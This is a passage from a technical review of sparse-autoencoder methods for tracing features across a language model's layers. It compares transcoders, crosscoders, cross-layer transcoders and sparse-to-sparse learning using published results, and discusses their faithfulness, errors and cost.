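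They tested these links by removing the closest match and checking whether the later latent stopped firing. It stopped more often than when they removed one of the five closest matches at random, so similarity partly predicts causal effect. Removing a match in the earlier stream had less effect if a match in the attention or MLP output was also active. Joint formation would produce this result, but the two matches could also carry the same information.

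Matching by activation compares when latents fire, which requires a large amount of text. It too can link latents with different labels. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) lists a pair with a similarity of 0.458 in which one latent's label is about administrative units, specifically "cant" or "cantonment", and the other's is "Cantonese". They probably matched because the words share letters.

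Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested how many causal links decoder cosine similarity misses. They examined groups of three latents in Pythia-160M: one in the residual stream after layer 7, one in the output of layer 8's MLP, and a target in the residual stream after layer 8. At tokens where the first two were active, they removed the MLP latent and measured the change in the target. They called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

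Of 262,735 such triples, 38,125 (14.5%) showed a strong effect. The share was 70.2% among triples in which the MLP latent and the target had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. High similarity is therefore a good, though imperfect, sign of a causal link. Low similarity is much weaker evidence that there is no link, because in 88.0% of the strong cases neither of the first two latents had a similarity of 0.7 with the target, and in 62.1% neither reached 0.4.

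This can happen when a target is the sum of several directions. If three directions at right angles to each other contribute equally, each has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with the target.

The 88.0% figure may exaggerate how many distinct links a similarity search would miss. One MLP latent with a strong effect on one target can appear in many triples, each with a different latent from layer 7. The SAEs also used TopK, so removing one latent's contribution can change which other latents are kept, even if there is no direct link between them. The result was weaker in Gemma-3-4B, where both similarities were below 0.7 in 53.6% of strong cases. For that model, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 triples their method ranked highest.

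Latents with similar directions at two layers do not necessarily play the same role either, because fewer layers remain to use the later one. Suppose that only layer 5 uses the direction for French text. Latents at layers 4 and 10 could have the same decoder direction and fire on the same tokens, but removing the one at layer 10 would change nothing. Removing a latent can also have a different kind of effect depending on the layer, as Cho and colleagues found when they removed single-token latents from early and late layers.

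### Persistence, amplification and cross-layer superposition

A persistent feature forms in one layer and stays in place through later ones. In cross-layer superposition, several layers represent a feature jointly, so no single layer contains all of it. Lawson and colleagues discuss this idea, but their SAE processes each layer's activation separately, so it does not test the idea directly. They first tried joining the activations from all layers into one long vector, which suits the idea better, but abandoned this because each latent would have a single value for all layers and could not be tracked from one layer to the next. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders are later attempts to train across layers.

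Whether an SAE can find a complete feature also depends on where it reads. In the earlier example, neither layer 4 nor layer 5 outputs the full direction, but the residual stream after layer 5 contains it, because the stream adds the two halves. An SAE trained there can find the complete feature, but it doesn't show that each layer contributed half. An SAE trained on the output of either layer might miss the feature, since each half is below the firing threshold of 0.8.

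Gradual growth fits joint representation, but it also fits early formation followed by amplification. A rise from 0.5 to 1.0 could mean that layer 5 worked out its half from separate evidence, or that it read the direction already in the stream and doubled it. An experiment could separate these explanations by removing layer 4's half, or by adding such a half to a text without the concept, and then measuring what layer 5 contributes:

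| Intervention before layer 5 | If the halves are independent | If layer 5 amplifies |
|---|---|---|
| Remove layer 4's half | Layer 5 adds 0.5, for a total of 0.5 | Layer 5 adds 0, for a total of 0 |
| Add a half where the concept is absent | Layer 5 adds 0, for a total of 0.5 | Layer 5 adds 0.5, for a total of 1.0 |

Both interventions are useful because networks sometimes compensate for damage, so layer 5 might add more than usual after a removal. Training classifiers on the layers' outputs would provide a further check. If layer 4 alone forms the feature, a classifier trained on its output should identify the concept about as well as one trained on both layers' outputs. If the two layers contribute separate evidence, the classifier trained on both should do better.

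In BERT, activations separated the verb "left" from the word's other uses better at layer 4 than at layer 2. Amplification alone would have raised the values for all uses without separating them, so the layers in between seem to have added information about the context. By layer 4, however, a single layer's activation was enough to distinguish the uses. This is evidence that several layers formed the feature, but not that it remained spread across them afterwards.

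Droste and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that came closer to the intervention in the table. They removed a latent from the stream after layer 7 and measured a latent in the next MLP's output. For 3,765 of the 4,096 pairs that their method ranked highest, the MLP latent fell by at least two standard deviations. This suggests that the MLP's output often depends on what the stream already contains, as amplification requires. However, these were the most promising pairs, and the two latents did not have to share a direction or a concept, so the MLP could have been using one feature to compute another.

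### What later layers do with a latent

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied how much a latent's effect on the output varies between texts. They used three SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. Wherever a latent was active, they removed it from the SAE's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers. They then measured how the logits of all possible next tokens differed from those in a run with the full reconstruction, so the SAE's own error did not distort the result.

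Removing a latent always shifts the reconstruction along the same decoder direction, but later layers can turn this shift into different changes in the logits. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the logits for text $i$, the agreement over $n$ texts is the average cosine similarity between pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

A value near 1 means that removing the latent has nearly the same kind of effect every time. Hoang and colleagues also looked for looser patterns, such as effects that stay within a few dimensions.

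One group contained latents chosen with *RAVEL*, the editing benchmark, for their role in changing which country the model says a city is in. The other group contained latents active in at least 90% of examples of a task that depends on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word, applying an invented rule or translating a word.

| Latents | Number tested | One consistent direction | Some low-dimensional pattern |
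|---|---|---|---|
| City and country, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14% |
| City and country, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36% |
| City and country, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30% |
| Prompt-dependent tasks, all designs | 239 | 3 | 1% |

The last row counts a latent once for every task in which it qualified.

The latents for prompt-dependent tasks still affected the model's accuracy. In a task that required matching words in the prompt to labels, removing nine TopK latents together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A latent that supports copying should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the logits can vary while its function stays the same. This would make its function hard to recognise from a list of the words it makes more likely in a few texts.

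Consistent directions were rare partly because of how Hoang and colleagues chose and classified the latents. For the ReLU SAE, the *RAVEL* procedure selected 12,900 latents, about a fifth of the dictionary, so many may have little to do with countries. Of the 239 latents for prompt-dependent tasks, 159 fitted none of the defined patterns, not even the category for diffuse effects. The study covers one layer of one model and measures only the final output, so it cannot show which later layers made the effect vary.

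### When one layer is enough

A single-layer dictionary can still detect a property at the layer where it was trained. If a latent reliably identifies French text at layer 10, a monitoring system can use it whether the direction came from layer 3 or from several layers together. Researchers can judge the latent by its accuracy on new text, and copies at other layers do not reduce that accuracy. They can also edit a feature at one layer without knowing where it originated, provided they measure the edit's effects on the texts where they intend to use it.

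Shi and colleagues rank claims about features from the weakest, that a feature is present in an activation, to the strongest, that it explains what the network computes. A successful probe supports a claim near the weak end. To support a claim near the strong end, researchers have to intervene on the feature and measure how the network's behaviour changes. A single-layer SAE can supply the latent for this intervention, but the measurement has to include later layers or the output.

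The choice of layer matters even for detection. In BERT, the direction for converted measurements would be useless as a detector at layer 6, where none of its 200 strongest responses fitted the pattern, whereas 95.5% did at layer 10.

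## Dictionaries trained across several layers

The loss of a standard SAE has no term for what the network does next with an activation. Several newer designs change what the dictionary reads, what it predicts, or both:

| Method | Reads | Predicts | What its latents can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | The input of one layer's MLP | The output of that MLP | A step of computation inside one layer |
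| Crosscoder | Activations at several layers | The same activations | A feature that several layers share |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones | Direct links from one layer to many later ones |
| Sparse-to-sparse learning | The residual stream at one layer | The latents active at the next layer | Which latents follow one another |

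### Transcoders

A transcoder imitates a layer's MLP. If $x$ is the MLP's input and $y$ its output, a TopK transcoder computes

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises $\|y - \hat{y}\|^2$. Each latent therefore links a condition on what enters the MLP to an effect on what comes out.

This makes connections between layers easy to calculate. If one latent writes along $d$ and a latent in a later layer reads along $e$, the first adds its value times $e \cdot d$ to the second's input through the residual stream, and $e \cdot d$ is the same for every text. Two SAE latents, by contrast, have the MLP's neurons between them, and how those neurons respond to a latent depends on the rest of the activation.

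Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from input to output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

With 32 active latents, the skip transcoder did better than the SAE on all four models. The first two measures are the fuzzing and detection scores introduced earlier, and the third is how much the model's prediction loss rises when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's:

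| Model | Fuzzing: SAE / skip | Detection: SAE / skip | Loss increase: SAE / skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% / 86.4% | 70.2% / 80.9% | 1.10% / 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% / 89.5% | 72.7% / 83.8% | 0.49% / 0.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.2% / 85.7% | 71.7% / 79.4% | 1.50% / 1.00% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% / 84.6% | 75.8% / 79.6% | 1.60% / 0.53% |

On Pythia-160M, an ordinary transcoder scored nearly as well on fuzzing (85.4%) but raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. With 64 active latents, it raised the loss by 1.46%, against 0.79% for the SAE. The better predictions therefore come from the skip connection, which uses every dimension at once and has no latents to label. Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting it to future work, so the skip connection does some of the MLP's computation in a way nobody has explained.

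Transcoders showed about as much feature absorption as SAEs and similar sparse probing accuracy. Changing the prediction target does not remove the causes of absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one.

Training on MLPs reduces the number of copies of a feature, because each MLP's output contains only what that layer adds. But if layers 4 and 5 each compute half of a feature, separate transcoders for those layers will still learn two latents for it.

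### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one set of latents for several layers together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic, add up contributions from the activations $a^{\ell}$ of all the layers:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,a^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\ell} = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}$$

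If $d_i^{\ell}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|a^{\ell} - \hat{a}^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{\ell} \|d_i^{\ell}\|$$

Each latent has one value per token and a separate decoder vector for each layer. The lengths of these vectors show at which layers the latent usually contributes, but not at which layers a feature is present for a particular token, because all layers share the latent's value for that token.

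The main appeal of a crosscoder is that it can need fewer latents than separate SAEs trained on each layer. Lindsey and colleagues imagine two features that persist through several layers and combine into a third, which also persists. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents, most of them copies, while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

A test on an 18-layer model compared one crosscoder for all layers with 18 separate SAEs. A crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for every layer, so training one with 10,000 latents takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each, or 180,000 in total. The crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs when both used the same total number of latents, but a higher loss when both used the same amount of computation. At large compute budgets, it was about half as efficient.

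The crosscoder's clearest advantage was that it needed fewer active latents than the SAEs to reconstruct the whole model at a given error. This is partly by design, since a feature present at all 18 layers counts once for the crosscoder and up to 18 times for the SAEs.

Lindsey and colleagues hoped to save computation by limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed roughly linearly as they widened the window from one layer to all 18, so no narrow window gave most of the benefit.

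Most latents were strongest at one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually. Many contributed at most or all layers. Their decoder directions were more stable from layer to layer than expected by chance, but still drifted substantially. This drift may partly explain why the latents in Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAE were active at only a few layers for any given token.

Another variant took the residual stream before an MLP as input and reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. Its latents fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. One output-only latent fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were latents for individual words of this kind in particular contexts. A single-layer dictionary could identify the general latent but not show that the MLP had built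 it from the specific ones.

### Latents that look exclusive

Researchers can also train a crosscoder on the activations of two models given the same text, such as a language model before and after fine-tuning for chat. The sparsity penalty can push a latent's decoder vector for one model close to zero even when both models represent the concept, so researchers may wrongly conclude that only the other model has it.

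Suppose a feature has strength 1 in model A and 0.15 in model B whenever its latent fires. The loss depends only on the product of the latent's value and its decoder length, so the value can be set to 1. The penalty then shortens the decoder vector in each model by $\lambda/2$, just as it shrinks latent values in an ordinary SAE, and sets it to zero if the feature's strength is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the length is 0.8 in model A and zero in model B. The latent looks exclusive to A, although B has the same feature at 15% of the strength. Refitting the decoder lengths without the penalty would recover the 0.15.

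The penalty also allows a shared feature to split into two latents that each write to one model, so that one concept looks like two exclusive ones. If the feature has strength 1 in both models, the penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$ for either the single shared latent or the two separate ones, and the loss is therefore the same. If the penalty used the length of the two decoder vectors joined into one, it would be only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, for the shared latent. Lindsey and colleagues note that this alternative is more efficient for the model as a whole, but they prefer the sum for finding latents specific to a layer or model.

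The same calculation applies across layers. A feature that is weak at layer 3 may get a decoder vector of length zero there, so in the crosscoder it would appear to start at a later layer than it really does.

Latents exclusive to one model have also been hard to interpret in practice. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues), another preliminary note from Anthropic, reports that they tend to fire often and on unrelated kinds of text. These are the latents a researcher would examine to learn what training added to a model.

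### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder combines the transcoder's target with the crosscoder's reach. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained at Anthropic, the latents at layer $\ell$ have the values

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell})$$

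and the prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from all layers so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The loss is the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty for each active latent. The penalty grows with the product of the latent's value and the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors, but levels off when that product is large.

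The team trained dictionaries with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They then replaced the MLPs with the dictionaries' predictions. With the largest dictionary, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original's in half of the test cases. These cases were somewhat difficult because the team used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

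To study a particular prompt, they add the remaining errors back in and fix the attention patterns, which determine what information each token takes from earlier ones. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. They then draw an attribution graph, whose arrows show how much each active latent adds to later latents and to the output. For a latent $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and a later latent $t$ at layer $\ell_t$, the part that travels directly through the residual stream is

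$$a_s \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} d_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the first latent's value, $d_s^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction along which the second latent reads.

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark", the graph made with a separate transcoder at each layer contained a seven-step chain consisting entirely of latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with latents at layer 1 that wrote directly to the later layers. On average, paths from the prompt to the output were 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

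Shorter paths also have fewer places where unexplained error can enter. Ameisen and colleagues' completeness score measures how much of the input to the important points of a graph comes from latents and prompt tokens rather than from unexplained errors. It was 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for separate transcoders. Their replacement score, which includes only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt, differed much more, at 0.61 and 0.37 respectively.

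Path length could account for most of this gap. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, about 60% remains after 2.3 steps. At 78% per step, about 40% remains after 3.7 steps. The estimate is rough, partly because the report illustrates path lengths and scores with different prompts. But it suggests that the cross-layer transcoder explains each step only slightly better and scores higher mainly because its paths have fewer steps.

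Researchers can test predictions from the graphs in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, one route handled the final digits and another the approximate size of the answer. When the team pushed the latents for "ends in 6" in the opposite direction, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the routes are separate. The same edit to the latents for "ends in 9" gave 91. Adding the remaining final digit to itself would explain the 98, but it would have given 92 in the second case.

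The strength of the connection between two latents in the graph predicted fairly well how removing the first would affect the second, with a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after a change, its effects in the graph's version of the model and in the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

### Skipped steps

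Merging the Copenhagen latents also hid an interaction that appeared in the separate transcoders' graph, where Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent and the two kinds then reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the network really does this, the shorter graph is wrong about how it reaches the answer. Lindsey and colleagues had already warned that the causal description from a cross-layer dictionary probably differs from what the network actually does.

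A one-week research project took this concern further. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the training loss actively encourages the omission of intermediate steps. In the write-up on the forum LessWrong, the researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes

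$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Layer 0 compares the inputs in each pair:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Layer 1 combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If the inputs differ in both pairs, two of the layer 0 values are 1 and $i = 1$. Otherwise $i = 0$.

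With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any latents at layer 1. Instead, four latents at layer 0 acted as a lookup table. Each activated for a different one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The transcoder's graph therefore shows the answer coming directly from the inputs, but the real network cannot compute the answer without its layer 1 neuron.

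Training favours this shortcut because it lowers the penalty. For example, a latent equal to $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$ fires only on the combination (1, −1, 1, −1). It must write 1 to each of $e$, $g$ and $i$, so its decoder has a length of $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73. A dictionary that follows the network needs one latent for each of these three values, and their decoder lengths add up to 3. Both reconstructions are exact, but the shortcut has a lower penalty under a simple penalty on value times decoder length. Separate transcoders cannot use this shortcut, because their layer 0 latents cannot write to layer 1.

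One reader replied that the shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. For the inputs (2, −1, 1, 1), the network computes $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, but a lookup table built from the latent above and its three counterparts wrongly gives $i = 0$, because none of the four latents is active. The trained dictionary may use different thresholds, so this example is only an illustration.

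The researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every input and still work differently. Another reader doubted that one case of a missed feature shows a general problem. The researchers answered that their argument is about the loss, which encourages such omissions everywhere.

The evidence from language models is less direct. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder and separate transcoders for each layer on GPT-2 small. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in layer 0 as in later layers, while the separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the output came from layers 0 and 1, while the separate transcoders' contribution built up evenly with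 depth.

Either skipped steps or correct merging would produce this pattern. If a feature forms at layer 1 and later layers only amplify it, a good cross-layer transcoder should attribute it to layer 1. The Gemma comparison also used public dictionaries from different groups, and these dictionaries may differ in other ways.

To distinguish the two cases, the researchers propose treating the earlier layer's output as a separate intermediate feature if it writes in a very different direction from the later layer's. The crosscoder results make this test less certain, because some single features seem to change direction considerably between layers. Removing the suspected intermediate feature from the network and measuring what later layers still compute would give stronger evidence.

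The usual interventions can fail to reveal that a graph skips a step in the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues often change a latent's contribution over a range of layers and keep the MLPs within that range from responding. If a researcher removes a shortcut latent from both layers of the small network, the answer disappears, as the graph predicts, but only because the intervention deleted it directly from layer 1. It would disappear whether or not layer 1 normally computed it from layer 0.

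There is also no established fix. Adding up each layer's decoder length separately, as the crosscoder loss does, would remove the discount for writing to many layers. In an informal test, one reader tried this with cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active latents were spread over the layers, which suggests that the discount is not the only cause.

### Predicting the next layer's latents

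Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, keep a dictionary at every layer and train each one to predict which latents will be active at the next. Their method, S2S, encodes the residual stream $h^{(t)}$ as a sparse code $z^{(t)}$ with TopK and uses it to predict the next state of the stream:

$$\hat{h}^{(t+1)} = W^{(t)}_{\text{dec}}\,z^{(t)} + b^{(t)}_{\text{dec}}$$

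The next layer's encoder, which no longer changes, then turns this prediction into latents $\hat{z}^{(t+1)}$. The loss compares them with the latents that the same encoder finds in the real activation:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \|\hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)}\|^2$$

In a preliminary phase, every dictionary is trained to predict the next activation using 64 active latents. The dictionaries are then trained in reverse order, starting at the last layer, with only 32 active latents. The last layer's dictionary is trained to reproduce the model's output probabilities.

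Unlike a cross-layer transcoder, S2S uses a separate latent for a persistent feature at every layer, but it is designed to show which latents follow from which. In GPT-2 Large, a latent for praise such as "excellent performance" had one dominant successor at each step from layer 14 to layer 17. A latent for reported speech split into one for the content and one for the attribution.

Kaneko and colleagues tested eight models with up to about 2 billion parameters against seven other methods. These are some of the results for GPT-2 Large, including an end-to-end SAE, which training adjusts to preserve the model's output:

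| Method | Top-5 share | Sentiment shift | Truthfulness gain | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.231 | 0.146 | 0.293 | 0.089 |
| Transcoder | 0.295 | 0.155 | 0.332 | 0.125 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.327 | 0.174 | 0.432 | 0.191 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.344 | 0.170 | 0.391 | 0.161 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.178 | 0.412 | 0.175 |
| S2S | 0.545 | 0.197 | 0.498 | 0.229 |

The top-5 share measures correspondence between neighbouring layers. It is the fraction of each latent's total connection weight to the next layer that goes to its five strongest targets. S2S had the highest share on all eight models.

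This score partly measures the training objective, as Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge, because only S2S trains latents to predict those of the next layer. It also suits some methods poorly, such as cross-layer transcoders, which try to represent a persistent feature only once. When a transcoder's latent has no clear successor at the next layer, the method may be working as intended.

A high top-5 share can mean little by itself. In a control experiment, the researchers learned a direct map from one layer's latents to the next, and the top-5 share rose to 0.766, above the S2S average of 0.537. But the latents' scores before TopK explained only 31% of the variation in the next layer's scores, compared with 59% for S2S.

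Another control continued training from the same starting point for the same number of steps, but kept the activation as the target. Its top-5 share on GPT-2 Large was only 0.314, so predicting latents produced the closer correspondence, rather than the extra training.

Steering is a more independent test. For each method, the researchers found which latents differed between positive and negative sentences, or between correct and incorrect answers, and changed them accordingly. They adjusted the strength of these changes so that every method altered the model's output probabilities by the same amount. S2S had the largest effect in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant in 12.

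The truthfulness results call for some caution. The paper defines the gain as a change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so 0.498 would mean almost 50 percentage points, a remarkable improvement for a model as small as GPT-2 Large. The paper finds its latents by contrasting correct and incorrect answers, a method that can select for typical wording, as Ma and colleagues found for reasoning. If correct answers tend to share a cautious style, strengthening that style could raise the score without making the model more truthful.

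In the ablation test, the researchers removed one to eight of the most active latents and measured how much further the output probabilities moved from the original. The effect averaged 0.216 for S2S and 0.185 for the end-to-end SAE across the eight models, although the end-to-end SAE had the larger effect on Pythia-160M. A large effect shows that strongly active latents matter to the output, but it doesn't show that their labels are correct.

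In a small test of the labels, one language model described 50 latents and their strongest successors, and another judged whether each pair referred to the same concept. The second model judged the concept to be the same for 72% of S2S pairs, 48% of pairs from the end-to-end SAE and 2% of random pairs. If the steps were independent, a rate of 72% per step would mean that only about 37% of chains kept the same concept over three steps. Some changes of concept may be real transformations in the network.

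### Errors, attention and cost

Dictionaries that span layers still leave part of the activation unexplained. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7% with about 235 latents active per token. In an attribution graph, the unexplained part appears as error nodes, which influence later latents but have no known causes. The researchers could usually find interesting paths through the graph that avoided these nodes. But when they used scrambled spelling to ask the model for malware, almost all the activation on the scrambled words was error, and they could not trace why the model refused.

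A larger omission is how the model chooses where to attend. The natural continuation of "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" is "Sally". The graph shows that information moved from the first "Sally" to the end of the text, but not why the model attended to that word. The reason is probably that it also followed "Aunt". Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

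The labels can also still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one latent in the arithmetic study detected sums ending in 5, because that fitted the texts on which it fired. When they plotted its values over all sums of two numbers below 100, they found that it detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. Such mistakes would be harder to find for most concepts, because nobody can list every case. The researchers also wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during", and no latent fired on all of them. In larger dictionaries, individual latents covered even fewer of these cases.

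The size of a cross-layer transcoder grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Each latent needs a decoder vector for its own layer and for every later layer, so a cross-layer transcoder for a network with $L$ layers has $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, while separate transcoders have $L$. For the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, that is 351 instead of 26. At the dictionary size that Kaneko and colleagues used, the decoders would contain about 30 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the network.

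They report that training a cross-layer transcoder for this model took 34.4 hours, compared with 12.3 for S2S and 8.2 for SAEs, all on a single processor with 80 GB of memory. It is unclear how the cross-layer transcoder fitted in that memory, because its decoder weights alone would take up about 60 GB at two bytes each, and training requires more.

Most of these comparisons use trained dictionaries or the network's own neurons as baselines, but one of the controls for S2S has a similar purpose to Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs. It uses the activation at one layer as the prediction for the next, without a dictionary. This explained 32% of the variation from layer to layer, while ordinary SAEs averaged 31% over the same eight models. A correspondence score at that level can therefore arise entirely because the residual stream changes slowly between layers.
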